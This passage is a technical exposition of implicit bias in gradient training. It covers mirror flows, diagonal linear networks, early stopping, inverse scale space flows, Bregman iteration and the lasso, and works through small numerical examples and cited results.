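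Woodworth and colleagues prove bounds on α for both limits. An α that grows polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the solution is enough to bring the squared ℓ2 norm within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum. Their guarantee of the same accuracy for the ℓ1 norm requires α to be at most about exp(−d/(εB)), where B is the smallest ℓ1 norm of any exact fit. They also show that α must be exponentially small in 1/ε for the potential to match the ℓ1 norm in every direction at once.

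On an individual dataset, a much larger α than the guarantee requires can be enough. For the running example with ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires an α of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in Pesme and Flammarion's parameterisation, but the table shows an ℓ1 norm within 4% of the minimum at α = 0.1. The example is easy because the first input is twice the second, which clearly favours β₁. If the second input is 1.9 instead of 1, the sparse fit (1, 0) still has the smallest ℓ1 norm, but α = 0.01 leads to (0.63, 0.39). Even α = 10⁻¹⁰ leaves the second coefficient at 0.09.

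Very small weights also make training slow, because the gradient with respect to the weights vanishes when they are all zero. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest α that still gives good predictions. In their sparse regression experiments, this value was extremely small when there were barely enough examples for the minimum-ℓ1 fit to work. With slightly more examples, much larger values also gave good predictions.

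Depth makes the ℓ1 limit easier to reach. If each coefficient is the difference between the Dth powers of two weights, the small-α limit is still the minimum-ℓ1 fit for every D ≥ 3, but α only needs to be polynomially small. An explicit penalty on the squared weights would instead amount to penalising Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparsity more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does.

In an ordinary linear model, training finds the exact fit whose weights are closest to the initial weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this fails for the squared-weight model with D = 2. The distance in weight space has the same two limits as the hyperbolic entropy, but it approaches the ℓ1 norm polynomially in α, while the entropy does so logarithmically.

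### Which parameterisations give a mirror flow

For a general parameterisation β = G(w), gradient flow on the weights w gives

dβ/dt = −J(w)J(w)ᵀ ∇L(β)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. This is a mirror flow if J(w)J(w)ᵀ equals [∇²φ(β)]⁻¹ for some potential φ. The difficulty is that many different weights can produce the same β while having different derivatives. In the diagonal network, the constant value of uᵢ² − vᵢ² removes this ambiguity.

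*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition under which a potential exists. Suppose one stretch of training moves the weights along the gradient of one coefficient, and another stretch moves them along the gradient of a second. The parameterisation is commuting if the order of the two stretches never affects the final weights. Li and colleagues prove that every commuting parameterisation gives a mirror flow, under technical conditions including that the weights can always change each coefficient independently. The potential depends on the parameterisation and the initial weights but not on the data or the loss.

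Any parameterisation that gives each coefficient its own weights is commuting, because changing one coefficient's weights does not affect the other coefficients. This covers u ∘ v and u² − v². For u² − v² with positive initial weights, Li and colleagues also prove that the flow converges to an exact fit, which earlier analyses had assumed.

Matrix factorisation, which represents a matrix as UUᵀ, generally fails the condition. Let U start as the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Training that increases only the top-left entry of UUᵀ can double the first row of U. Training that increases only the top-right entry mixes the two rows, and can replace them with √2·(row 1) + (row 2) and √2·(row 2) + (row 1). After both steps, the bottom-right entry of UUᵀ is 6 if the doubling came first and 3 if the mixing came first.

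No potential φ can explain both results. In a mirror flow, the starting value of ∇φ and the accumulated loss gradients determine the final value of ∇φ, and hence the final matrix. The two orders give the same accumulated gradients but different final matrices. Li and colleagues prove this in general for UUᵀ, using losses that can change during training. The condition they prove necessary is slightly weaker than commuting, so a small gap remains in the theory.

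Conversely, every smooth mirror flow results from gradient flow on some parameterisation. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which places a curved space inside a flat one without changing its distances. The proof shows that a suitable parameterisation exists but gives no practical way to construct it.

Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, extend the account to some parameterisations that do not give an ordinary mirror flow. Their main example is β = Ww, where W is a matrix and w a vector. This is a two-layer linear network in which every input connects to every hidden unit. If WᵀW = wwᵀ at the start, the coefficients follow

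d/dt ∇φ(β) = −‖β‖^(1/2) ∇L(β), with φ(β) = ⅔‖β‖^(3/2)

The extra factor ‖β‖^(1/2) changes the speed of the flow but not its path. The total change in ∇φ(β) is still a weighted sum of the rows of X, so the flow ends at the exact fit with the smallest Bregman distance from the starting point.

Earlier work had found this equation but assumed that the flow converges. The second derivatives of φ do not exist at β = 0, so standard convergence results do not apply. Vega and colleagues prove that the flow exists for all time and converges, with the excess loss falling at least as fast as a constant divided by t. They assume that the initial loss is lower than the loss at β = 0, which keeps the path away from that point.

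Unlike the diagonal network, the fully connected network does not tend towards sparse solutions. Starting from β = (0, 1) in the running example, it reaches about (0.33, 1.34), whereas ordinary gradient flow reaches (0.4, 1.2). Starting from (0, 0.01), it reaches about (0.76, 0.48). As the start approaches zero, the limit approaches (0.8, 0.4), the minimum-ℓ2 fit. Small initial weights therefore lead to a sparse solution only with a suitable parameterisation.

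Vega and colleagues apply the same method to weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of β separately. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) describes another extension, to flows whose potential changes over time. This extension also relies on a commuting condition.

### Stopping a mirror flow when the data are noisy

An exact fit reproduces the noise in the targets, whichever potential selects it. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020), in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, analyse what happens if training stops sooner. They compare the path with a fixed reference β′, such as the true coefficients. For squared loss,

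−d/dt D(β′, β(t)) = L(β(t)) − L(β′) + ½‖X(β(t) − β′)‖²

While the right side is positive, the flow moves closer to β′ in Bregman distance. The right side can become negative only after the model fits the noisy targets better than β′ does.

The distance starts at D(β′, β₀) and cannot fall below zero. For any ε > 0, the right side must therefore drop to ε or less by time D(β′, β₀)/ε. When it first does so, the model's training loss is at most ε above that of β′, and the model is no further from β′ than at the start. This argument holds for every potential, but it only proves that a good stopping time exists. It doesn't show how to find that time, which depends on the unknown β′.

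For the hyperbolic entropy, Vaškevičius and colleagues turn this into a bound on prediction error. They assume that the targets equal Xβ′ plus independent noise with light tails and standard deviation at most σ, and that each column of X has length at most κ√n. If α² is at most about 1/(22d) times the smaller of ‖β′‖₁ and 1, then mirror descent with small enough steps has, at some iteration, a mean squared error of at most

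36 κσ‖β′‖₁ √(log d / n) · log(3/α²)

This error compares the predictions with the noiseless targets at the training inputs, and the bound holds with high probability. Apart from the last factor, the bound has the best possible worst-case rate when only the ℓ1 norm of β′ is limited. Unlike earlier analyses of similar algorithms, this one does not require small groups of columns of X to be nearly orthogonal.

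The condition on α is much milder than the one for reaching the ℓ1 limit. With 1,000 inputs and ‖β′‖₁ ≥ 1, it allows an α of about 0.007. But the constants are too large for the bound to predict accuracy in practice. If κ, σ and ‖β′‖₁ all equal 1, the bound needs more than about 1.1 million examples to improve on the guarantee for predicting zero everywhere.

The advantage appears much sooner in simulations. Vaškevičius and colleagues generated 200 examples, each with 100 inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Ten of the inputs had true coefficients of ±1. Averaged over 100 runs, the lowest excess risk along the gradient descent path was nearly ten times the lowest along the hyperbolic entropy path.

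They also compare the whole path with constrained estimators, which minimise the training loss within a given Bregman distance R of the start. For each R, there is a stopping time at which the expected excess risk of mirror flow satisfies almost the same upper bound as that of the constrained estimator. This result assumes bounded targets and predictions but does not require the true relation to be linear. Unlike the factor of 1.69 between gradient flow and ridge, it compares upper bounds, so the actual risks could differ by more than the bounds do.

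## What is an inverse scale space flow, and why does it find sparse solutions?

In the running example, the diagonal network with small initial weights came close to the sparse fit (1, 0), but its second coefficient never became exactly zero. An inverse scale space flow reaches (1, 0) exactly. It is a mirror flow whose potential has a kink at zero, so it can hold some coefficients at zero while it fits others. The method comes from research on removing noise from images.

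### Adding back what the penalty removed

One way to denoise an image is to find an image close to it that has a small total variation, which is roughly the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising total variation removes noise and still allows sharp edges, but it also reduces contrast. *An Iterative Regularization Method for Total Variation-Based Image Restoration* (Osher, Burger and colleagues, 2005) discusses the example of a bright disc on a black background, where the penalised solution is a dimmer disc even if the image has no noise.

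Their remedy is Bregman iteration. Let J be the convex function that measures complexity, such as total variation or the ℓ1 norm, and start from β₀ = 0 with the subgradient p₀ = 0. Each step chooses βₖ to minimise

D(β, βₖ₋₁) + hL(β)

and then updates the subgradient to pₖ = pₖ₋₁ − h∇L(βₖ). Here h > 0 is the weight on the loss, and D is the Bregman distance for J, with pₖ₋₁ as the subgradient at βₖ₋₁. The first step is the ordinary penalised problem, because D(β, 0) = J(β). Later steps charge only for moving away from the previous solution.

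In denoising, this is the same as adding what the penalty removed back to the noisy image and denoising the sum. Suppose the disc has brightness 10 and the penalty lowers it by 5. The first step gives a disc of brightness 5. Adding back the missing 5 makes the input 15, and the second step lowers this to 10, the correct value. With h five times smaller, the penalty removes up to 25 at each step. The first two images are black, the third has a disc of brightness 5, and the fourth is correct.

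The loss cannot rise from one step to the next, because the previous solution is at Bregman distance zero from itself, and any solution with a higher loss would be a worse choice than keeping the previous one. If the iteration continues for long enough, it reproduces the noisy image. But Osher, Burger and colleagues prove that the iterates first get closer to the noise-free image in Bregman distance, as long as the misfit to the data exceeds the noise level. A common stopping rule is based on this result.

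### From iteration to flow

Osher, Burger and colleagues noticed that halving a small h doubled the number of steps needed but hardly changed the final image. They conjectured that the iteration approximates a continuous flow. Burger, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Inverse Scale Space Methods*, derived this flow by dividing the subgradient update by h and letting h go to zero:

dp/dt = −∇L(β), where p is a subgradient of J at β

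The flow starts with β = 0 and p = 0. It has the same form as a mirror flow, with p in place of ∇φ(β).

Inverse scale space flows are named after scale space methods, an older family of denoising methods that start from the noisy image and gradually smooth it, so that small features disappear before large ones. An inverse scale space flow starts from a blank image and moves towards the noisy one, and large features return first. *Inverse Scale Space Iterations for Non-Convex Variational Problems* (2022) describes the large-scale details as the image's structure and the fine ones as its texture. In *Inverse Scale Spaces for Nonlinear Regularization* (2006), Lie and Nordbotten applied an approximation of the flow to a medical scan, where large structures appeared early and noise appeared late.

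For total variation, "large" refers to both width and brightness. A single disc of brightness b and radius R stays invisible until t = 2/(bR), then appears at full brightness, so a disc ten times wider or ten times brighter appears ten times sooner. *Inverse Scale Space Decomposition* (2016) proves a similar result for images that are sums of suitable components. If the components satisfy an orthogonality condition and one further condition, each appears at full size, at a time inversely proportional to its size.

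The order depends on J. If J(β) = ½‖β‖² and X is the identity, every pixel approaches its noisy value at the same relative rate, so the flow does not denoise, as Burger, Gilboa and colleagues point out.

Early comparisons with the total variation penalty were favourable but small. In *Nonlinear Inverse Scale Space Methods for Image Restoration*, Burger, Osher and colleagues tuned or stopped each method so that its misfit matched the noise level. On an image of simple shapes, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 7.4 to 9.9 with the penalty, 11.8 with Bregman iteration and 12.5 with an approximation of the flow. On a satellite image, the penalty reached 14.3, Bregman iteration 15.1 and the approximation 14.8. In a one-dimensional test, the approximation reached 21.6 and the penalty 17.7, but a direct computation of the flow reached only 17.1.

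### Solving the flow for the ℓ1 norm

For J(β) = ‖β‖₁, each pᵢ equals the sign of βᵢ, or lies anywhere from −1 to 1 if βᵢ is zero. Burger, Möller and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Inverse Scale Space Method for Compressed Sensing*, show how to solve this flow exactly, without approximating it by small time steps:

1. Start with every coefficient and every pᵢ at zero. Each pᵢ changes at a constant rate, given by entry i of Xᵀ(y − Xβ).
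2. When some |pᵢ| reaches 1, refit the coefficients by least squares, using only the inputs with |pᵢ| = 1. Each of these coefficients must either have the same sign as its pᵢ or be zero.
3. Hold the new coefficients fixed while p continues to change at its new rate. Refit when another |pᵢ| reaches 1, and finish when Xᵀ(y − Xβ) = 0.

This procedure satisfies the flow equation because a refit leaves the loss with zero slope along every nonzero coefficient, which keeps the corresponding pᵢ at 1 or −1, as required. If the sign constraint forces a coefficient to zero, the slope can move its pᵢ back between −1 and 1, so inputs can leave the model as well as enter it. Between refits, p changes linearly and β stays fixed, so the solution is piecewise constant in time.

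The ℓ1 norm's kink at zero makes the solution sparse because it lets pᵢ move anywhere between −1 and 1 while βᵢ remains zero. If the potential were smooth and strictly convex, any change in ∇φ(β) would also change β. With the ℓ1 norm, an input enters the model only if its accumulated gradient reaches 1 in absolute value. If other inputs fit the targets before then, the gradient vanishes and the input never enters.

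In the running example, Xᵀy = (4, 2), so p = (4t, 2t) at first. At t = 1/4, p₁ reaches 1 while p₂ is 0.5. Refitting the first coefficient alone gives 2β₁ = 2, so β jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The loss is now zero, so the flow stops.

The flow also finds the sparse solution in the harder version of the example, where the second input is 1.9. At t = 1/4, p₂ is 0.95, just below the threshold, so β again jumps to (1, 0). The diagonal network with α = 0.01 reached (0.63, 0.39) on the same data.

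When the flow ends at an exact fit, that fit has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all exact fits. The proof is the same as for mirror flows, with the subgradient p in place of ∇φ(β). *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) covers Bregman iteration among the algorithms for finding this fit. The exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is often the sparsest one, but not always, and which fit has the smallest norm depends on the units of the inputs. If the second input in the running example is 10 instead of 1, it enters first, at t = 1/20, and the flow ends at (0, 0.2).

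The procedure resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that repeatedly adds the input most correlated with the current residual and then refits by least squares. Both methods add the same first input. After that, matching pursuit selects inputs using only the current residual, while the flow uses p, which also contains the gradients from earlier stages. Matching pursuit also has no sign constraint and never removes an input. Burger, Möller and colleagues expected these differences to help the flow most on problems where matching pursuit performs badly.

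### Why large coefficients keep their full size

The difference from a penalty is easiest to see when X is the identity matrix, so each coefficient has its own target. Let y = (3, 1, 0.2). Each pᵢ grows as yᵢt, and the coefficients become nonzero at t = 1/3, 1 and 5, each jumping straight to its full value. The table compares the flow at t = 2 with the lasso at λ = 1/2 and with ordinary gradient flow at t = 2.

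| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Third coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse scale space flow | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasso | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient flow | 2.59 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Gradient flow has fitted 86% of every target, so it shrinks all three coefficients by the same proportion and sets none to zero. The lasso removes the smallest coefficient but also subtracts 0.5 from the other two. At a lasso solution, the loss gradient for each nonzero coefficient must have size λ to balance the penalty, so some misfit remains. In the inverse scale space flow, by contrast, once a coefficient is nonzero, its pᵢ can stay at 1 only if the loss gradient for that coefficient is zero, which means that the coefficient is fully fitted.

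In signal processing, the lasso rule in this example is called soft thresholding and the inverse scale space rule is called hard thresholding. *Iterative Regularization and Nonlinear Inverse Scale Space Applied to Wavelet Based Denoising* (Xu and Osher, 2006) shows how Bregman iteration leads from one to the other. The first step is soft thresholding at 1/h. After k steps, a coefficient is still zero if its target is at most 1/(kh) in absolute value, and equals its target if the target is larger than 1/((k − 1)h) in absolute value. Between these limits, the coefficient is partly shrunk. As h goes to zero with kh = t fixed, the two limits meet and the rule becomes hard thresholding at 1/t.

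Xu and Osher tested these rules on a noisy image expressed in wavelets, which are localised patterns of different sizes. They again matched the misfit to the noise level. The signal-to-noise ratio was 12.03 for soft thresholding, 13.04 for hard thresholding, 13.56 for Bregman iteration and 13.45 for a version of the flow with a slightly smoothed ℓ1 norm.

Keeping coefficients at full size also means that a little noise can change the flow's solution abruptly when a target is near the threshold. At t = 2, raising a target from 0.49 to 0.51 moves its coefficient from 0 to 0.51, while under the lasso the coefficient moves only from 0 to 0.01. Any noise in a large target also remains in the flow's coefficient.

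### The lasso as an average of the flow

Osher, Ruan and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions*, obtain the same flow by differentiating the optimality conditions of the lasso. Write β̂(t) for the lasso solution at λ = 1/t. It satisfies

p̂ = tXᵀ(y − Xβ̂), where p̂ is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β̂

Differentiating with respect to t gives

dp̂/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xb), where b = β̂ + t·dβ̂/dt

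As long as the signs of the lasso coefficients stay the same, p̂ᵢ is constant for every nonzero coefficient, so the corresponding entries of Xᵀ(y − Xb) are zero. So b is the ordinary least-squares fit on the inputs the lasso has selected, without any shrinkage. Replacing b with β in the differentiated equation gives the inverse scale space flow.

The derivation also explains the lasso's shrinkage. Since b is the derivative of tβ̂, the lasso solution at λ = 1/t is the average of b from time 0 to time t. Osher, Ruan and colleagues prove that the lasso solution equals the time average of the inverse scale space path if the flow never drops an input it has added. In the example with X as the identity, the second coefficient is 0 until t = 1 and 1 afterwards, so its average up to t = 2 is 0.5, which is the lasso value in the table. Similarly, the ridge solution is an average of the gradient flow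 path, but over exponentially distributed stopping times.

### Recovering the relevant inputs from noisy data

When the data are noisy, the flow has to be stopped early because it eventually uses irrelevant inputs to fit the noise. Osher, Ruan and colleagues give conditions under which all the relevant inputs enter before any irrelevant ones. They assume that y = Xβ* + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and only s of the d coefficients in β* are nonzero. To keep the formulas short, we also assume that each column of X has length √n, where n is the number of examples.

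Two conditions concern the inputs. The first is that the relevant columns are not close to linearly dependent. If Xₛ contains only these columns, the smallest eigenvalue of XₛᵀXₛ/n must be at least some γ > 0. The second, called the irrepresentable condition, limits how well the relevant columns can approximate an irrelevant one. If we predict any irrelevant column from the relevant columns by least squares, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at most 1 − m, for some margin m between 0 and 1.

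Under these conditions, no irrelevant input enters before the time

τ = m / (2σ√(n log d))

with probability at least 1 − 2/(d√(π log d)). If every nonzero true coefficient is also large enough, then at time τ the flow has selected all the relevant inputs with the correct signs. Its solution is then exactly the least-squares fit that someone would compute if they knew the relevant inputs in advance. This fit is unbiased, meaning that its average over the noise is β*. "Large enough" means at least

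σ√(log d / n) times the larger of 4/√γ and 8(2 + log s)/(γm)

A rough calculation explains the form of τ. Noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ√n to the gradient for each input, and the largest of d such amounts is about σ√(2n log d). Noise alone therefore takes until about t = 1/(σ√(2n log d)) to push any |pᵢ| to 1. If the columns are nearly uncorrelated, a true coefficient of size b adds about nb to the gradient and enters at about t = 1/(nb). It enters before the noise does if b is larger than about σ√(2 log d / n). More data shortens both times, because the loss is a sum over examples, but the signal's time shrinks like 1/n and the noise's only like 1/√n.

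The number of examples required by the guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, as it did for the diagonal network in the rich limit. But the constants are large. With σ = 1, γ = 1, m = 0.5 and five relevant inputs whose coefficients are all at least 1 in size, the guarantee requires about 23,000 examples for 1,000 inputs and about 46,000 for a million inputs, so only the second problem is overparameterised. When some coefficients are too small for the guarantee, Osher, Ruan and colleagues still prove that at some time up to τ the error ‖β − β*‖ is of order σ√(s log d / n), which is the best possible worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor. In practice σ and m are unknown, so people need a stopping rule based on the data.

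The lasso selects the right inputs under nearly the same conditions, but its coefficients are still biased at that point. Statisticians often correct this bias by refitting the selected inputs with least squares. The flow combines selection and refitting, and a single run produces the whole path. This saves computation but does not make the selection much more reliable.

Osher, Ruan and colleagues ran simulations whose results are consistent with this. They generated 80 examples with 100 nearly uncorrelated inputs, 30 of which had true coefficients with absolute values of at least 1. They scored how consistently the relevant inputs entered before the irrelevant ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Over 100 runs with σ = 1, the average score was 0.921 for the flow and 0.913 for the lasso, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 for each. With σ = 3, the averages were 0.852 and 0.853.

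### When relevant and irrelevant inputs are correlated

Without the irrepresentable condition, the flow can select the wrong inputs even if the data contain no noise. Consider three examples and four inputs, with the columns

x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0), x₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), x₄ = (0.6, 0.6, −0.53)

Suppose only the first two inputs are relevant and both have a true coefficient of 1, so y = (1, 1, 0). The correlations with the targets are then 1 for each relevant input and 1.2 for each irrelevant one. At t = 0.83, p₃ and p₄ reach 1 while p₁ and p₂ are still at 0.83. The refit gives β = (0, 0, 0.83, 0.83), which matches the targets exactly, and the flow ends without using a relevant input.

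The irrepresentable condition fails here because the least-squares prediction of x₃ from x₁ and x₂ has coefficients 0.6 and 0.6, which add to 1.2. If both coefficients were 0.4, with the third entries of x₃ and x₄ adjusted to keep their lengths the same, the sum would be 0.8. The relevant inputs would then enter first, at t = 1, and the flow would end at the true coefficients.

No stopping time fixes the first case, because the true solution is not on the path. The lasso also fails there, because the wrong fit has a smaller ℓ1 norm (1.67) than the true one (2). More generally, Osher, Ruan and colleagues note that when the condition fails, there are sparse signals that the flow, the lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit all fail to recover, even without noise.

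### Linearised Bregman iteration

The exact procedure requires a constrained least-squares fit whenever the set of active inputs changes. Linearised Bregman iteration avoids this by taking gradient steps. It starts from z₀ = 0 and β₀ = 0 and repeats two lines:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + ηXᵀ(y − Xβₖ)

βₖ₊₁ = κ · shrink(zₖ₊₁, 1)

Here η is the step size and κ > 0 is a constant. The function shrink(z, 1) moves each entry of z towards zero by 1, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is 1 or less.

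This is mirror descent with the potential

φ(β) = ‖β‖₁ + ‖β‖²/(2κ)

The subgradients of φ at β have the form z = p + β/κ, where p is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm. The first line moves z down the loss gradient, as mirror descent does with ∇φ(β). The second line finds the β that has z as a subgradient, which is unique because of the quadratic term in φ. With the ℓ1 norm alone, p₁ = 1 would be compatible with any β₁ ≥ 0, so p would not determine the coefficient.

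With κ = 10 and η = 0.02 in the running example, z grows by (0.08, 0.04) at each step while β is zero. Both coefficients stay at zero for 12 steps. On the 13th, z₁ reaches 1.04 and β₁ becomes 0.4. The next two values of β₁ are 0.88 and 0.976, and it converges to 1. z₂ levels off at 0.55, so β₂ stays at exactly zero.

Linearised Bregman iteration resembles iterative soft thresholding, a standard lasso algorithm that also alternates gradient steps with shrinkage. Iterative soft thresholding starts each gradient step from the shrunken coefficients and, with a fixed threshold, converges to the lasso solution for one value of λ. Linearised Bregman iteration instead carries z over without shrinking it, so a coefficient at zero keeps its accumulated gradient. Its iterates trace an approximate path from the simplest solution to an exact fit.

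The constant κ controls how closely this path follows the inverse scale space flow. In the small-step limit with a single input equal to 1 and a positive target y, the coefficient is zero until t = 1/y and then follows y(1 − e^(−κ(t − 1/y))). When κ is large, this rise is almost a jump. In the simulations with σ = 1, the average selection score rose from 0.875 at κ = 4 to 0.920 at κ = 1,024, close to the flow's 0.921. But a large κ requires small steps. The iteration is stable if η < 2/(κλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, so doubling κ roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given time.

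If the iteration runs until it fits the data exactly, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest φ. For small κ, the quadratic term dominates and this fit is close to the minimum-ℓ2 fit. For large κ, it is close to a minimum-ℓ1 fit, and Burger, Möller and colleagues cite a proof that it is a minimum-ℓ1 fit once κ passes a finite threshold. In the running example, any κ ≥ 1 leads to exactly (1, 0). When the second input is 1.9, the threshold is 19. The diagonal network has no such threshold, but with time rescaled, it approaches an inverse scale space flow as α goes to zero.

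## Why does a network started near zero follow the same flow?

Pesme and Flammarion prove that when the weights u and v of a diagonal linear network follow gradient flow, its coefficients β = u ∘ v follow the inverse scale space flow in the limit where the initialisation scale α goes to zero. This happens even though the network contains no ℓ1 norm and no threshold.

### Speeding up time

Very small weights barely move, so at any fixed training time the coefficients tend to zero as α → 0. To get a nonzero limit, we have to train for longer as α shrinks.

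The weight equations show how much longer. Let g = −∂L/∂βᵢ, which stays nearly constant while all the coefficients are tiny. Then

d(uᵢ + vᵢ)/dt = g(uᵢ + vᵢ)

If g is positive, the sum uᵢ + vᵢ grows exponentially. It starts at √2·α, so it takes a training time of about ln(1/α)/g to reach order 1. If g is negative, uᵢ − vᵢ grows in the same way and the coefficient becomes negative. Pesme and Flammarion therefore measure time in units of ln(1/α), so an accelerated time t corresponds to a training time of ln(1/α)·t.

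In training time, the network is a mirror flow that moves ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) down the loss gradient. Dividing this quantity by ln(1/α) gives a variable pᵢ that moves down the loss gradient in accelerated time. The network and the inverse scale space flow then differ only in how p relates to β:

| | How p moves | How p relates to β |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal network | dp/dt = −∇L(β) | pᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) / (2 ln(1/α)) |
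| Inverse scale space flow | dp/dt = −∇L(β) | p is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β |

The difference disappears as α goes to zero. If βᵢ stays at a positive value, pᵢ tends to 1, and if it stays at a negative value, pᵢ tends to −1. If |pᵢ| stays strictly between 0 and 1, then |βᵢ| is approximately ½α^(2−2|pᵢ|), which tends to zero. In the limit, p therefore meets the conditions for a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β. Equivalently, the network's potential divided by ln(1/α) tends to the ℓ1 norm.

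So pᵢ measures a coefficient's growth on a logarithmic scale. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, a coefficient is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ when pᵢ = 0.5 and only 0.005 when pᵢ = 0.9.

Pesme and Flammarion derived an algorithm for computing the limiting path. After submitting their paper, they learned that Burger, Möller and colleagues had developed the same algorithm, called the adaptive inverse scale space method, to solve ℓ1 problems efficiently. Their work did not involve neural networks.

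### Plateaus and jumps

In the running example, the inverse scale space flow jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 0) at t = 1/4. In the network, the second coefficient stays tiny if α is small, so we can ignore it. Once β₁ is much larger than α², its learning rate is about 2β₁ and its loss gradient is −4(1 − β₁). In training time, it therefore follows

dβ₁/dt = 8β₁(1 − β₁)

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. Solving it for different values of α gives these times:

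| α | Training time until β₁ = 0.5 | Training time from β₁ = 0.1 to 0.9 | Accelerated time until β₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.269 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.84 | 0.55 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻¹²⁰ | 69.2 | 0.55 | 0.250 |

The wait before the rise grows with ln(1/α), but the rise always takes the same training time. In accelerated time, the rise becomes a jump at t = 1/4.

During each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle of the training loss, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The gradient with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ ∂L/∂βᵢ, and the gradient with respect to vᵢ is uᵢ ∂L/∂βᵢ. Both are zero if uᵢ = vᵢ = 0, even when changing βᵢ would reduce the loss. Moving only one of the two weights away from zero doesn't change the loss, because their product remains zero. Moving both by small amounts changes it only in proportion to the product of those amounts,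 so the weights take a long time to leave the saddle.

Pesme and Flammarion prove that every point with zero gradient is either a saddle or a global minimum. At a saddle, β minimises the loss over its nonzero coefficients, with the others held at zero. The least-squares refits in the inverse scale space flow produce coefficients of this kind. The training loss therefore falls in steps, with each plateau at the loss of a sparse least-squares fit.

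Weights keep the growth they made on earlier plateaus, so a coefficient with pᵢ = 0.9 can activate before one with pᵢ = 0.2, even if the first has a smaller gradient at the current saddle. Orthogonal matching pursuit would instead always choose the coefficient with the steepest loss gradient there.

### A coefficient that switches off

Coefficients can also return to zero, as in a two-coefficient example from Pesme and Flammarion. The matrix XᵀX has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and the targets are y = Xβ* with β* = (−0.2, 2). There is only one exact fit, β* itself, so the example is purely about the route. In the limit of small α, the network passes through four stages:

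| Accelerated time | β | p at the end of the stage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 20/3 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.12 |
| 20/3 to 70/3 | (0, 1.6) | (−1, 1) | 0.012 |
| after 70/3 | (−0.2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

(Pesme and Flammarion divide the loss by the number of examples, which is 2 here, so their times are twice as long.)

At the start, Xᵀy = (0.2, 0.16), so p₁ reaches 1 first, at t = 5. Fitting the first coefficient alone gives 0.2, which has the opposite sign to the first coefficient of β* because the first input is correlated with the second and accounts for part of its effect. The gradient for the second input is then 0.12, so p₂ rises from 0.8 to 1 by t = 20/3.

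Both coefficients can now be positive, but the exact fit has β₁ = −0.2. A negative β₁ would require p₁ = −1, and p₁ cannot jump from 1 to −1 because it changes at a finite rate. The best fit with two nonnegative coefficients is (0, 1.6), so the first coefficient drops to zero as the second becomes positive. The gradient then lowers p₁ at a rate of 0.12, and it reaches −1 at t = 70/3.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theory of how two-layer networks learn features, explains this delay through the weights. Since uᵢ² − vᵢ² keeps its initial value of 2α², the product uᵢvᵢ can change sign only if the weights pass back through their initial values. In the example, this happens at t = 15, when p₁ = 0. The weights spend the first half of the wait undoing the growth of the positive coefficient and the second half growing a negative one. This plateau takes 71% of the time needed to reach the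 exact fit, although only 9% of the initial loss is left.

In experiments with random data, Pesme and Flammarion found more complicated paths in which several coefficients switched off at the same time. They prove that the loss falls at every jump and that there are at most 2^d jumps, where d is the number of coefficients.

The route is much simpler when every small group of inputs is nearly uncorrelated and the nonzero true coefficients are few and well separated in size. The coefficients then activate one at a time, from largest to smallest, and none switches off.

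### How small is small enough?

The theorem assumes little about the data. The columns of X must be in general position, which rules out certain exact coincidences and holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. The number of examples can be larger or smaller than the number of coefficients. The largest distance between the network's path and the limiting path then goes to zero over any bounded stretch of accelerated time that stays away from the jumps.

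However, the theorem does not establish how fast this happens as α shrinks. Pesme and Flammarion observed that the approximation quickly got worse after each saddle, and used values as small as α = 10⁻¹²⁰ in their experiments.

The harder version of the running example, where the second input is 1.9, shows why such values can be necessary. The inverse scale space flow leaves p₂ at 0.95 and β₂ at exactly zero, but in the network β₂ is about α^0.1. Getting β₂ below 0.01 requires α ≈ 10⁻²⁰, and getting it below 0.001 requires α ≈ 10⁻³⁰, which is close to the smallest numbers that single-precision arithmetic can handle. So an irrelevant coefficient is effectively zero only if its |pᵢ| stays well below 1.

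Reducing α increases training time more moderately, because the jump times grow only with ln(1/α). Reducing α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ roughly doubles the time needed to reach the exact fit.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study the same trade-off for random Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion. For small α, they find an early plateau followed by a descent on a timescale of ln(1/α). With fewer examples than inputs and no weight penalty, the training loss eventually falls exponentially, but more slowly for smaller α. On sparse problems, a smaller α therefore gives better predictions at the end of training but slows the final convergence.

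### Averaging the path gives the lasso

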